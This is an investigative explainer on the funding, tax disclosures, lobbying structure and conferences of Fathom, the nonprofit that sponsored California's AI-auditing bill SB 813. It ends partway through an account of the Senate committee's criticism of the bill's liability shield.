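# Fathom's funding: the money behind the Ashby Workshops and California's SB 813

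## What Fathom is and what a US nonprofit must disclose about its money

Fathom is a San Francisco nonprofit that works on AI governance. It runs polls, publishes policy papers, makes grants and hosts the Ashby Workshops, an invitation-only conference. Fathom's *Insights* reports that the second workshop, held in early 2026 at a resort in Middleburg, Virginia, drew over 150 people from government, industry, academia, civil society and the arts. Fathom's main project is legislation. It sponsored SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that the law sets up a framework for outside bodies to assess AI systems and models. Fathom's *Approach*, on the group's website, describes it as a charity "funded by philanthropists" and states that it takes no donations from corporations,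 including AI developers. It does not name the philanthropists there, and the public has no list of who is funding its effort to change AI law in California and other states.

SB 813 is based on an idea called independent verification. A government decides what outcomes it wants from AI products, on matters such as safety, privacy and security, and accredited private bodies separate from the developer check whether a product meets them. These bodies are called independent verification organizations, or IVOs. In Fathom's model, a product that passes gains an advantage in court, such as a rebuttable presumption of compliance, which means the court assumes the developer met the standard unless the other side shows otherwise.

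### The founders and the change of leadership

Fathom (2024), the release announcing the group and its first $25 million, names three founders: Blake Pierson as chief executive, Andrew Freedman as chief strategic officer and Julie Crabill as chief communications officer.

Freedman's earlier career was mostly in Colorado politics. According to the biography in *A New Vision for Advancing AI Governance with Andrew Freedman* (2025), a podcast page from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, he was chief of staff to the state's lieutenant governor, and in that job he set up an Office of Early Childhood and secured a $45 million education grant. He also managed Colorado Commits to Kids, a school-funding campaign that raised $11 million in three months, but voters rejected its ballot measure in 2013. According to Fathom's launch release, he also put Colorado's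 legal cannabis system into effect, which meant creating rules for an industry that no government had regulated before. He later became a partner at Forbes Tate Partners, a government-affairs firm in Washington, where he led coalition work on technology and newly regulated industries. He has a law degree from Harvard.

Bri Treece, now Fathom's president, came from the AI safety field. CSIS's *A Deep Dive Into IVOs with Fathom's Bri Treece* describes her as a former chief operations officer of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that works on the societal risks of AI. It also describes her as the founder of the center's Action Fund, an advocacy group that connects technical experts with policymakers. Her FAR.AI profile, *Bri Treece*, credits her with two decades in healthcare and AI and lists her as a director of that nonprofit too.

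Most of this is self-description or close to it. CSIS and Fathom have ties. Gregory Allen, who hosted Freedman on the podcast, was among Fathom's advisers at its launch, and his center at CSIS was one of the first two members of Fathom's research network. The job titles are probably reliable, but the claims of achievement are less certain.

There is much less information about Pierson. The launch release describes Pierson as an "entrepreneur and builder" with more than a decade in Silicon Valley, but names no company. Pierson was still chief executive on 21 October 2025, when Fathom (2025) announced that its staff had more than doubled. By June 2026, Fathom's team page listed Freedman as chief executive and Treece as president, and neither Pierson nor Crabill appeared on it. The byline of Freedman and Hadfield (2026), an opinion piece in *Fortune* that August, gives Freedman the same title.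 So the handover happened in the eight months after October 2025. Fathom appears not to have announced it or given a reason. The tax returns for 2025 and 2026 may narrow the date, since a charity has to list everyone who served as an officer during the year.

The team page also lists Treece as a co-founder, unlike the launch release. Freedman is the only person Fathom named as a founder in both 2024 and 2026.

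Two of the sixteen staff on that page work on "philanthropic partnerships". One of them, Jamie Van Leeuwen, joined in October 2025 to lead what Fathom called the continued growth of its donor partnerships, so the group was evidently still looking for money beyond its launch funding. It has also continued to seek public standing. On 29 October 2026 it announced an Executive Council of former governors, national security leaders and AI experts (Fathom, 2026).

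### How to trace money into a charity

Fathom is a US charity with 501(c)(3) tax status. Donors to such a charity can deduct their gifts from taxable income. In return, the charity must limit its lobbying and, once it is past a small size, file a public return each year called Form 990. The form reports the charity's total income, spending, assets and officers' pay, and describes its main activities. An attached schedule lists grants of more than $5,000 to other US organizations and names each recipient.

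The form therefore gives much more detail about money going out than about money coming in. Cause IQ, a database of nonprofit returns, reproduces Fathom's 2024 return in *Fathom Ai*. The return lists a $1 million grant to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, but it reports the $12.1 million Fathom received that year as a single line for grants and contributions. The information is also slow to appear. A charity whose year ends in December can, with an extension, file as late as the following November, and Cause IQ added Fathom's 2024 figures only on 6 February 2026.

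A charity reports its donors' names to the IRS, the federal tax agency, on a separate attachment called Schedule B, but the public does not see the names. The charity must list those who gave $5,000 or more in the year, although one with broad public support may use a higher threshold. According to the Journal of Accountancy, section 6104(b) of the tax code requires the IRS to open nonprofit returns to the public but does not let it release contributors' names or addresses, except for contributors to private foundations. Adler & Colvin's *Exempt organizations can redact donor identifying information* (2015), a note by a law firm for nonprofits, adds that the IRS must black out those details before releasing a return, and that the charity may do the same when someone asks it for a copy.

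This secrecy has two gaps. First, IRS rules leave the gift amounts on Schedule B open to inspection unless they would identify the donor. The copies of returns on GuideStar, a widely used database, omitted Schedule B when Adler & Colvin wrote, so a person who asks a charity directly may learn more than one who searches online, such as whether one gift or forty made up most of a year's income. Second, any contributor named in a charity's application for tax-exempt status is subject to disclosure, according to the IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications*.

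California used to require every charity that raised money there to give its Schedule B donor list to the state attorney general in confidence. The US Supreme Court struck down the requirement in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), ruling that it burdened donors' freedom of association. California, which enacted SB 813, therefore has no routine way to learn who funds the bill's sponsor. Outsiders also cannot use Fathom's tax return to check its statement that it takes no corporate money.

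#### Starting from the giver

A donation to Fathom is often easier to trace through the donor's filings than through Fathom's. A private foundation is also a 501(c)(3), but its money typically comes from a single person, family or company, and the law requires it to disclose more. Its return, Form 990-PF, lists the recipient, purpose and amount of each grant it paid. Its own Schedule B is also public, without redaction, as Inside Political Law's *Reporting donors names to IRS no longer required for certain nonprofits* (2020) notes. If a family foundation gave Fathom $2 million, the public could learn this from the foundation's return but not from Fathom's.

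A researcher can look for such a grant by searching other organizations' tax returns for Fathom's name. Matches can be hard to confirm because "Fathom" is a common name, the group's legal name is Fathom AI Inc., and the grant list in Form 990-PF has no column for the recipient's tax number, which would settle doubtful cases. A search that finds nothing is weak evidence that no grant was made, because the foundation may not have filed yet. The search also cannot identify people who gave directly, because individual tax returns are confidential.

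A donor-advised fund hides the original donor even when the grant appears on a public tax return. The donor pays money into an account at a sponsoring charity, such as the charitable arm of an investment company, and takes the tax deduction immediately. The money then legally belongs to the sponsor, but the donor may recommend at any later time that the sponsor grant some of it to Fathom, and the sponsor nearly always agrees. The sponsor lists the grant to Fathom among thousands of others on its own Form 990. It also reports the number and total value of its donor-advised accounts, but does not have to disclose which account a grant came from or who advises that account. A private foundation can also pay into a donor-advised fund, in which case the foundation's return lists the sponsor but not the final recipient.

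#### What Schedule A can reveal

Schedule A of Form 990 still gives an indirect measure of how far a charity depends on a few people. A charity uses it to show that it qualifies as a public charity instead of a private foundation. James Moore's *Schedule B Strategy*, a guide from an accounting firm, notes that Schedule A is public and reports support in aggregate. The usual standard is that at least one-third of a charity's support must come from the public, according to TaxSlayer Pro's *When is Schedule B Form 990 required*, which is written for tax preparers.

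The calculation covers five years, and anything one donor gives above 2 percent of the charity's total support does not count as public. For a charity with $10 million in total support, the cap is $200,000 per donor. If one donor gave $6 million and thousands of small donors gave the other $4 million, the charity can count $4.2 million, or 42 percent, as public support, and it passes. If three donors gave the whole $10 million, it can count only $600,000, or 6 percent. Schedule A shows the total above the cap, $5.8 million in the first case and $9.4 million in the second, so a reader can see that a few donors gave most of the money without learning who they are.

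A charity that gets less than a third of its support from the public can still qualify with a tenth if other facts show that it is publicly supported. Below a tenth, it normally becomes a private foundation, and its donors' names become public. A charity's large donors can therefore stay anonymous only if it has enough other support.

For Fathom this test has two weaknesses. The first is that a charity does not have to work out the percentage in its first five years. It ticks a box instead, and keeps its public status so long as it could reasonably expect to meet the test later. Cause IQ gives 2024 as the year Fathom was formed but also records a short return for 2023. Either way, the 2024 return falls within the five years. It should still show the excess, because that line comes before the box. The more serious weakness is that the 2 percent cap does not apply to gifts from other publicly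 supported charities, which usually include the sponsors of donor-advised funds. If the $6 million donor in the example gave through a donor-advised fund, all $6 million would count as public support. A high excess on Schedule A is still good evidence of a narrow base of donors, but a low one may mean only that large donors gave through such funds.

### Trade associations and bill sponsors

A 501(c)(6) is a business league or trade association. ProPublica's *Association For Competitive Technology*, an entry for one such group in its database of tax returns, describes the type as existing "for the improvement of business conditions" and notes that donations to it are not tax-deductible. In exchange, a 501(c)(6) has no fixed cap on lobbying, while a charity may spend only a limited part of its money on trying to influence legislation. This is usually why a charity with legislative aims works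 alongside one. Fathom's tax return assigns its lobbying to a separate 501(c)(6) called Meridian Governance.

The two also differ in what they must disclose. Unlike a charity, a 501(c)(6) has not had to name its donors even to the IRS since the agency changed its rules in 2020, as Nossaman's *New IRS Rule Allows Many Nonprofits to Withhold Donor Information* explains. The IRS made the change because it did not need the names to do its work, and redacting them took staff time and risked leaks. A 501(c)(6) still reports its total income and spending on Form 990. But outsiders who want to know where its money comes from depend almost entirely on its funders' returns, and a company that pays dues to a trade association files no public return listing those dues.

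In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside person or group that proposes the bill, often drafts much of it, and works for its passage by finding supporters and answering objections. The legislator who introduces the bill is called its author, whereas in the US Congress that member is called the sponsor. Fathom (2026) used both terms in the California sense the day after the final vote, when it described SB 813 as "authored by Senator Jerry McNerney, and sponsored by Fathom". A sponsor has no vote, and the author decides which amendments to accept. Sponsoring a bill does not in itself oblige a group to name its donors.

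Treece's former organization, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, had already co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large AI models. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, two months after Fathom's launch.

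## 2024: the $25 million launch, the donors and the first tax return

Fathom announced its launch in a press release on 23 July 2024. It cited "$25 million in funding" in the subheading and described itself in the text as "launching with $25M dedicated to its efforts". Neither phrase shows whether Fathom had already received the money, how long it expected the money to last or how many people had given it. The release names three founders, seven advisers and two pollsters, but no donors.

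By then Fathom had spent about three months running focus groups and meeting civic, business, technology and policy leaders. Its first plans were to do more public-opinion research, set up a network of research centers and hold an annual summit, the first on 7–9 January 2025. The network began with two centers working on AI and national security, one at the think tank RAND and the other at CSIS. Fathom intended to add others on business and on democracy.

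Fathom published its first poll the same day. FTP Insights, a polling firm, surveyed 1,515 registered voters online between 1 and 5 July, with one Democratic and one Republican pollster as partners. Fathom (2024) reports that 66 percent of voters thought government had a role in setting guardrails for AI, but 57 percent did not trust the federal government to do it properly. Sixty-five percent trusted a public-private coalition of companies, scholars and policy experts, compared with 50 percent for the AI companies and 45 percent for the federal government. This result helped the case for independent verification, the public-private policy that Fathom later promoted. But it is weak evidence of support for any particular law, because the coalition did not exist and voters were comparing an idea with institutions whose failures they already knew.

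### The 2024 return

Fathom's return for 2024 is the first to show its finances. For 2023 the group filed only Form 990-N, an electronic postcard for very small charities that contains no accounts. Cause IQ gives these figures for the year to December 2024:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Contributions and grants received | $12,127,300 |
| Miscellaneous revenue | $1,190 |
| Total revenue | $12,128,490 |
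| Total expenses | $5,832,833 |
| Surplus (revenue minus expenses) | $6,295,657 |
| Total assets at year end | $7,275,611 |

Fathom reported no income from services, events or investments, so it was funded entirely by gifts. The surplus would have covered about 13 more months at the 2024 rate of spending, but fewer once the staff grew in 2025.

The assets are about $980,000 larger than the surplus. Money left over from 2023 can explain very little of the difference, because a new charity may file the postcard only if it received, or donors pledged, $75,000 or less in its first tax year. Fathom probably ended 2024 owing most of the $980,000. The debt could be unpaid bills, grants it had promised but not yet paid, or money it had taken in advance for the January conference.

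Fathom also reported no investment income, which is odd. Interest rates on cash were between 4 and 5 percent for most of 2024, so $6 million in an ordinary interest-bearing account would have earned more than $20,000 a month. Fathom may have kept its money in an account that paid no interest, or much of the $12.1 million may have arrived near the end of the year or consisted of pledges that donors had not yet paid. The balance sheet in the full return separates cash from pledges, but Cause IQ's summary gives only the total.

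### The $12.9 million difference

Fathom announced $25 million but reported $12.1 million in contributions for the year, about $12.9 million less. The difference did not come in earlier, because Fathom's 2023 filing was the IRS postcard return for organizations with very little income.

The simplest explanation is that donors promised $25 million over several years and gave about half of it in the first year. Whether the return fits this depends on how Fathom keeps its accounts. Under accrual accounting, which most large charities use, a firm promise counts as revenue in the year the donor makes it, even if the cash comes later. A conditional promise counts only once the charity meets the condition, for example by hiring a team or raising matching money. Under cash accounting, promised money counts only when the donor pays it.

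Fathom probably used accrual accounting. California requires a charity with revenue of $2 million or more to have its accounts audited under standard accounting rules, which require the accrual method. The apparent debts at the end of 2024 also suggest accrual accounting, because cash accounts do not normally include unpaid bills. If Fathom did use it, the $12.1 million already includes every firm promise that donors had made by December 2024, and the other $12.9 million was conditional, informal or somewhere else.

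An informal commitment would be quite normal if the donor used a donor-advised fund, because the donor cannot bind the fund's sponsor to pay. A donor could set aside $25 million in such a fund for Fathom and tell the founders, but Fathom would record only the grants that the sponsor approved. "Dedicated to its efforts" would fairly describe that arrangement, though nothing in the return shows that it happened.

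Meridian Governance, Fathom's separate lobbying entity, may also have held part of the money, since the $25 million could have been the budget for both. But there is little reason to think Meridian held close to $12.9 million in 2024, because Fathom's return records no lobbying that year and the launch release does not mention Meridian.

Finally, Fathom may not have raised the full $25 million by the time it announced the sum. Start-ups and campaigns sometimes announce a target or a verbal understanding as if it were money in hand. The wording of the release is evidence against this, since "launching with" $25 million implies that Fathom had the money or had been promised it. Fathom's later fundraising does not show that it had raised less, because a group with $25 million in firm commitments would also want to raise more.

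Payment in installments best fits the wording and the return, though this is an inference. The return shows that $25 million had not reached Fathom by the end of 2024, so it would be wrong to say that Fathom "raised and spent" $25 million in its first year, or to treat the launch figure as its annual budget. The audited accounts could explain the difference, because standard accounting rules require a note on conditional promises. California law makes these accounts open to public inspection, so anyone may ask Fathom for them.

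### An organization with no reported employees

The return lists zero employees. But Fathom had three founders with executive titles in July 2024, and a staff that "more than doubled" in 2025 could hardly have started at zero.

On Form 990, a charity reports the number of people on the wage statements it filed under its own tax number. It can properly enter zero if another company runs its payroll and files the statements under that company's number. Small organizations often hire a firm called a professional employer organization to handle wages, taxes and health insurance this way. Fathom's people could also have worked as independent contractors, or a related organization such as Meridian could have employed them and charged Fathom for their time.

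Cause IQ lists six outside vendors for Fathom but leaves their names blank, so its entry does not show which of these arrangements Fathom used. The full return would narrow the possibilities, because Form 990 reports salaries separately from fees to outside firms, lists the five highest-paid contractors that received more than $100,000, and shows officers' pay, including money from related organizations.

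Whether the tax return shows the full cost of Fathom's work depends on who paid the staff. If a payroll firm paid them, Fathom's expenses already include their wages, and the $5.8 million is close to the full cost. If Meridian or a donor paid some of them directly, the full cost was higher.

### Eight grants

Fathom gave away $1,557,500 in eight grants, about 27 percent of its expenses. Kindora, a database that nonprofits use to look for funders, lists them all:

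| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | $1,000,000 | Its AI program |
| Aspen Institute | $300,000 | Projects of Aspen Digital, its technology program |
| The Creative Coalition | $67,500 | Sponsorship of a dinner for entertainment industry leaders |
| Credo 23 Foundation | $50,000 | Sponsorship of a film festival |
| Foundation for American Innovation | $50,000 | General operating support |
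| Harvard Kennedy School | $50,000 | A lab on democratic reform at its Ash Center |
| Effective Institutions Project | $20,000 | Its work advising on grants |
| The Future Society | $20,000 | The Athens Roundtable, a conference on AI governance |

The grants almost certainly belong to 2024, although Kindora dates them to 2025. Beside them it shows revenue of $12.1 million, expenses of $5.8 million and assets of $7.3 million, the same figures as in Fathom's 2024 return. Cause IQ, using that return, lists the three largest grants with the same amounts and purposes and counts five more, for a total of eight. Kindora's 2025 is probably the year Fathom filed the return. Kindora's other labels are also unreliable. It gives the source as Form 990-PF, the private foundation return, but describes Fathom as a public charity. It also calls Fathom a provider of donor-advised funds, a business that Cause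 IQ's account of the return doesn't mention.

Carnegie, a foreign-policy think tank in Washington, received 64 percent of the money Fathom gave, and Carnegie and Aspen together received 83 percent. Both are large, established institutions that bring officials and experts together. A smaller grant went to the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank that generally favors light regulation. Smaller grants also went to the Creative Coalition and Credo 23, which gave Fathom a connection to the entertainment industry, where many writers and actors see AI as a threat to their work.

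Fathom's tax return, as reproduced by Cause IQ, divides the group's work into two programs, "brand and coalition building" and "policy and politics", and mentions grants only under the first. That program aims to establish Fathom as a "thought-leader" in AI governance and build support for its proposals, and Fathom sometimes pays like-minded groups to help. So Fathom tied these grants to its policy aims rather than presenting them as general philanthropy. They do not count as lobbying, though. A charity may spend without limit on research, dinners and conferences as long as the money does not go toward influencing particular legislation.

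RAND and CSIS are not on the list, although their centers were the first members of Fathom's research network. The centers may have joined without payment in 2024, or Fathom may have paid them under research contracts, which charities report as fees rather than grants. Fathom's June 2026 team page lists affiliates from two of the recipients. Danielle Allen directs the Harvard lab, and Dean Ball and Zach Graves work at the Foundation for American Innovation. None of the three was among the advisers Fathom announced at its launch.

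Excluding grants, Fathom spent $4,275,333 that year. This had to cover staff, polling and focus groups, communications, and any advance payments for its January conference. Cause IQ does not break this down further.

### Who gave the money

A search of the web and the news found no named donor to Fathom for any year. The launch release, the poll report, Fathom's October 2025 announcement of new staff and the funding statement on its website name none. A full check of foundations' grant lists and the tax returns of the large donor-advised fund sponsors could still find a payment to Fathom AI Inc., especially by searching for its tax number, 93-4840479, on forms that list recipients' numbers.

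Fathom already had its $25 million, or the promise of it, on the day the public first heard of the group, so the money came from people or institutions the founders had approached privately, probably only a few. Small donors who found the group online could hardly have given much of the $12.1 million in the remaining five months of 2024. At least one donor must have been willing to back a new organization that had published no work and gotten no law passed.

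Fathom and Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders of work on AI risk, have both given grants to the Effective Institutions Project, which advises donors. Open Philanthropy's *Effective Institutions Project AI Governance Work* records a grant of $400,000 over two years for fundraising, philanthropic advising, research and outreach on AI governance. Sharing a grantee is not evidence that Open Philanthropy also funds Fathom, because two funders often support the same group without either giving to the other.

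### The policy on corporate money

Fathom's policy begins "We do not take donations from corporations". Its examples are frontier labs, which build the most advanced AI models, and the FAANG companies, which are Facebook (now Meta), Amazon, Apple, Netflix and Google. Fathom also rules out gifts from foreign entities associated with "countries of concern".

The 2024 launch release did not contain this sentence. Fathom's website prints it at the foot of its pages, including below its copy of the announcement, so a reader could easily take it for a promise made at the launch. The sentence is in the present tense, so read strictly, it describes what Fathom does now, not where its first $12.1 million came from.

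The policy rules out the most direct conflict of interest, in which an AI developer such as OpenAI or Google funds Fathom while Fathom writes rules for assessing that developer's products. The ban also extends beyond AI, since the labs and FAANG companies are only examples. It should also exclude companies that test and audit AI systems, which stand to gain customers from a law on independent verification.

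It does not exclude the people who own or work for those companies. A founder, early employee or investor can sell AI shares and give Fathom millions of dollars as a personal gift. This is probably the most important gap, because much of the new private wealth in San Francisco comes from AI. Such a donor may share the company's financial interests, but may also want stricter rules than the company does. Some of the people who worry most about AI risk made their money in the industry. The source of a donor's money is therefore a reason to want to know who the donor is, but it does not prove what the donor wants.

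It is less clear whether the ban covers company foundations. Many large companies give through a foundation that is legally separate but funded by the company, and Fathom does not say whether it counts these as corporations. In the strict legal sense, "corporations" would include nearly every foundation, since most are nonprofit corporations, as Fathom itself is. Fathom must therefore mean businesses, but that could still include foundations that businesses control. Outsiders can partly check whether company foundations fund Fathom, because those that are private foundations must publish their grants.

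Donor-advised funds make the policy harder for Fathom itself to apply. Companies can open these funds and ask the sponsor to withhold their names from the recipient, so Fathom could receive corporate money without knowing it. Fathom could prevent this by refusing anonymous grants or by asking each sponsor whether the donor is a business, but it has not published any such procedure.

The policy also covers only donations, so a company could still pay Fathom for a service, a conference ticket or a membership. The 2024 return shows no income from services, so this did not happen on any reported scale that year. By June 2026, Fathom's staff included a director of member services and a vice president of services for AI assurance providers, which are companies that test AI systems. The titles suggest that Fathom then had, or planned to have, organizations as members. Fathom's team page does not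 identify the members or indicate whether they pay.

It is also unclear whether the policy extends to Meridian. In the statement, Fathom describes itself as a 501(c)(3) and then says what "we" do not accept, so read literally, the policy covers only the charity. A business league like Meridian normally gets its money from company dues, and a rule that bound only Fathom would allow corporate money to fund the lobbying but not the research. Fathom could extend the policy to Meridian by adding its name to the sentence.

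The clause on foreign money is narrower than the one on companies. US rules define "countries of concern" differently. The Treasury's restrictions on investment abroad apply the term only to China, including Hong Kong and Macau, while the Justice Department's rule on bulk personal data adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. Fathom does not say which list it follows. Under either, a foundation in Britain or a Gulf Arab state could give to Fathom without breaking the policy.

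## 2025: conferences, fellows, lobbying and the first version of SB 813

Fathom held the first Ashby Workshops, the annual summit it had promised at its launch, on 8 and 9 January 2025 at the Salamander Resort in Middleburg, Virginia, about an hour from Washington. Fathom's *The Ashby Workshops 2025 Report* (2025) puts attendance at 180 leaders from government, business, academia and civil society. The event was invitation-only, closed to the press and held under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it or who else was there.

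### What the workshops cost and who paid

Part of the cost is public because congressional staff attended, and House rules require them to disclose the details of privately funded trips. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Employee Post-Travel Disclosure Form* covers the trip by Alexandra Seymour, then staff director of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure protection. Fathom spent $740 on two nights' lodging for Seymour, $680 on meals and $25 on a pen and notebook, a total of $1,445. It reported no spending on Seymour's transport.

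Fathom also told the House that it was "covering accommodations for all participants". If every guest cost as much as Seymour, 180 guests would have cost about $260,000. That figure excludes meeting rooms, staging, staff time and any speakers' fees, so the full bill was probably much higher. The filing does not show who paid for flights. In *From the Thick of It*, the psychoanalyst Todd Essig, one of the guests, recalls sharing a limousine from the airport with about eight other people, but does not mention who paid for it or for the airfare.

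On the House form, sponsors must also generally name the source of any outside funds they accepted for the trip. Fathom left that line blank, which is some evidence that no company or other donor paid specifically for the event. The form does not cover who funds Fathom in general.

### Who came in 2025 and what they concluded

Fathom listed seven House employees who had confirmed they would attend. They worked for the Speaker's office and for the committees on homeland security, energy and commerce, the judiciary, and oversight. The workshop ended eleven days before Donald Trump's second inauguration, and Fathom told the House that it would help guide the priorities of the new administration and Congress. This would not normally count as lobbying, because it was not about a particular bill.

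Fathom's *The Ashby Workshops*, the web page for the 2026 event, lists some of the 2025 guests, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, and Mick Mulvaney, a former congressman and Trump administration official. Tino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment, also attended. Carnegie had received Fathom's largest grant in 2024.

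Speakers on the main stage covered AI and China, democracy, regulated markets and the investor's view. The agenda also included three and a half hours of small-group workshops. Essig's group discussed what AI could do where markets fall short. Facilitators wrote down participants' ideas, and Fathom combined them into a short public report and a longer one for attendees only.

According to the public report, guests agreed most strongly that the United States must lead the world in AI and that the public needs AI education. They also wanted flexible governance and better ways for outsiders to evaluate AI models, and many favored testing requirements to guard against the most extreme risks. Several groups favored strong liability for systems that fail and cause harm. Eleven weeks later, Fathom was sponsoring a bill that would have protected certified developers from most such liability.

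Fathom has since credited the 2025 workshop with "launching and advancing" its model of independent verification. The public report only modestly supports this claim, since it endorses outside evaluation but never mentions private certifying bodies. Fathom also traces the model to earlier academic work by Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and the policy writer Dean Ball. The workshop may have helped the idea mainly by introducing its supporters to each other, but outsiders cannot check this because guests are not allowed to report who said what.

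### The 2026 workshop

Fathom held the second workshop at the same resort on 2–4 February 2026, with over 150 guests. The speakers included the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, and the Labor Department's chief lawyer, Jonathan Berry. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each sent a senior policy official, and executives came from Morgan Stanley, JPMorgan Chase, Stripe and Target. Fathom refuses donations from AI companies, but it invites their staff to the discussions from which it draws its policy recommendations. A search found no House travel filing for this event, so there is no similar record of what Fathom paid.

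Fathom's *The Ashby Workshops* (2026), its report on the event, argues that institutions, not technology, now limit the responsible use of AI. This time Fathom called directly for independent verification organizations. It also urged early action on child safety and fraud, and legal protection for safety researchers.

Participants in one session designed an independent body that would rate AI products for children and have access to companies' private data. They then concluded that the most dangerous interactions would be ones no rating system had anticipated. The same problem limits any scheme that certifies a product before the public uses it, including Fathom's.

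### Fellows and new staff

Fathom (2025) announced a fellows program on 27 January 2025, less than three weeks after the first workshop. The program's best-known member is Ball, who joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in early 2025 and helped draft the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's AI strategy. Ball then left government for the Foundation for American Innovation, and Fathom announced that October that Ball had "quickly rejoined" the program.

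The word "rejoined" matters because Ball publicly praised SB 813 at about the time of his first Fathom fellowship, which must have fallen between the program's launch in January and his White House job. State Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, released its text on 26 March 2025 with supporting quotations from Ball and Hadfield. *McNerney Introduces Bill to Establish Safety Standards for Artificial Intelligence*, the press release from his office, described this as praise from "top AI academics". It identified Ball only as a research fellow at George Mason University and did not mention any connection to Fathom, the bill's sponsor.

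A search found no statement on whether Fathom pays its fellows. The October announcement does not mention pay, and the 2024 tax return covers the year before the program began. The 2025 return might help, but it would probably name a fellow only if that person were highly paid.

That October, Fathom also announced that it had more than doubled its staff. It named nine new people, two of them senior advisers, which suggests that it had no more than eight before. Jamie Van Leeuwen and Adam Edgerton took jobs in donor relations, and Jake Swanton took charge of work with state legislatures and governors' offices. Fathom hired from both parties. Shana Mansbach, the new head of communications, had worked for Kamala Harris and Nancy Pelosi, while Max Docksey, a senior adviser, came from the Republican National Committee. Hadfield was the other senior adviser.

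The cost of this growth is not yet public. A search found no 2025 tax return for Fathom, and the latest one on Cause IQ is for 2024. The extended filing deadline was in mid-November 2026, so Fathom may have filed a 2025 return that the databases do not show yet.

### Meridian Governance and the lobbying limit

In its 2024 return, Fathom assigned any lobbying to Meridian Governance and reported none for that year. A sponsor that employs a registered federal lobbyist may host House staff only at a one-day event and must justify a second night of lodging. Fathom paid for two nights and left the justification blank on the House travel form, so it presumably told the House that it had no such lobbyist. Keeping lobbyists off the charity's payroll may therefore help Fathom as a conference host, though nothing shows that this is why it set up Meridian.

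Lobbying had begun by March 2025. McNerney's office said Fathom was sponsoring SB 813 and "engaging through their advocacy arm, Meridian". The legislative record, however, mostly names Fathom, the charity. The Senate Judiciary Committee listed Fathom, not Meridian, as the sponsor, and CalMatters' *Fathom* page, in its database of bill positions, records Fathom's support for SB 813 and for AB 1405, a bill to register AI auditors.

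It matters which of the two paid, because only the charity has a limit on its lobbying. A charity can choose to have the limit set as a share of its spending. On Fathom's 2024 expenses, the calculation is:

| Part of 2024 expenses | Share allowed for lobbying | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Remaining $4,332,833 | 5% | $216,642 |
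| Total: $5,832,833 | | $441,642 |

Fathom could therefore have spent up to about $442,000 on lobbying that year, including at most a quarter, about $110,000, on urging the public to contact legislators. These figures assume that Fathom chose this test and that all its expenses count toward it, although the rules exclude some fundraising costs. If Fathom did not choose the test, it falls under an older and vaguer rule that lobbying may not be a "substantial part" of a charity's activities.

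The limit grows slowly for an organization of Fathom's size. If spending doubled in 2025, the limit would rise only to about $733,000. That would still pay for a serious campaign in one state, but Fathom's co-founder, Andrew Freedman, suggested to Politico that other states could copy the bill and create a policy "that can be national, even if it's not federal". State Senator Jerry McNerney's office excerpted the Politico article under the title *How Big Tech is trying to shut down California's AI rules*.

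Giving money to Meridian does not free Fathom from its own lobbying limit. If Fathom gives Meridian funds without restricting them to charitable purposes, tax rules treat the gift as lobbying by Fathom, up to the amount that Meridian spends on lobbying. Meridian can lobby without a cap only if it uses money from other sources, such as dues or gifts from donors who do not need a charitable deduction.

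A web search found no tax return for Meridian and no state or federal lobbying reports for either organization, so how much they spent and which firms they hired, if any, remain unknown. The search did not cover the two official databases, California's Cal-Access and the federal lda.gov, where any lobbying reports should appear. California requires an organization that hires lobbyists to report its payments every quarter.

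### SB 813 as Fathom first sponsored it

The version of SB 813 that Fathom sponsored in spring 2025 would have created private certifiers called multistakeholder regulatory organizations, or MROs. Any organization could apply to California's attorney general with a plan for auditing AI developers and handling risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The attorney general would judge the applicant's staff, methods and independence from the AI industry, but could not change the plan. Designation as an MRO would last three years, but the attorney general could revoke it sooner if, for example, the MRO misled the state or a product it had certified caused significant harm.

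Certification was voluntary. Developers who got it gained an affirmative defense, which defeats a lawsuit even when the plaintiff proves the harm. If an MRO had certified a product when it injured someone or damaged property, the victim could not recover damages unless the misconduct was intentional.

#### The scholars' letter

Fathom published an open letter supporting the bill on 21 April, eight days before its first hearing. Fathom's *Prominent AI Scholars Back Private Governance Model in California* (2025) names 21 signers, including Bengio and two other leading AI researchers, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They argued that AI changes too quickly for ordinary agencies to regulate, but that independent experts could keep revising their standards. They also argued that legal protection would give developers a reason to take part, and that the public could read the standards.

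The letter also had political value. Politico's *Voluntary AI rules are getting critics to yes* noted that some signers had opposed SB 1047, the AI safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, or had stayed out of the debate over it. One former critic was Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, which received $50,000 from Fathom in 2024. Several other signers had ties to Fathom: Gregory Allen had advised it at its launch, Bengio and Lessig had attended Ashby, and Hadfield became a senior adviser later that year. None of this shows that Fathom bought their support. Hadfield's work helped inspire the bill, and Fathom naturally seeks out people who already like the idea.

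The letter shows support for adaptable expert standards more clearly than for the legal shield, which the signers described only as "certain legal protections". The signers also wrote that MROs would include industry leaders, while business groups opposed the bill partly because they believed it excluded industry.

#### The dispute over the liability shield

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a staff analysis for the 29 April hearing, is the most detailed criticism of this version. Committee staff liked the idea of independent experts checking AI products but called the legal protection "near total immunity". They gave the example of a company that puts certified self-driving software in its cars, notices serious safety problems and sends the cars out anyway. If one of those cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the software's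 developer.

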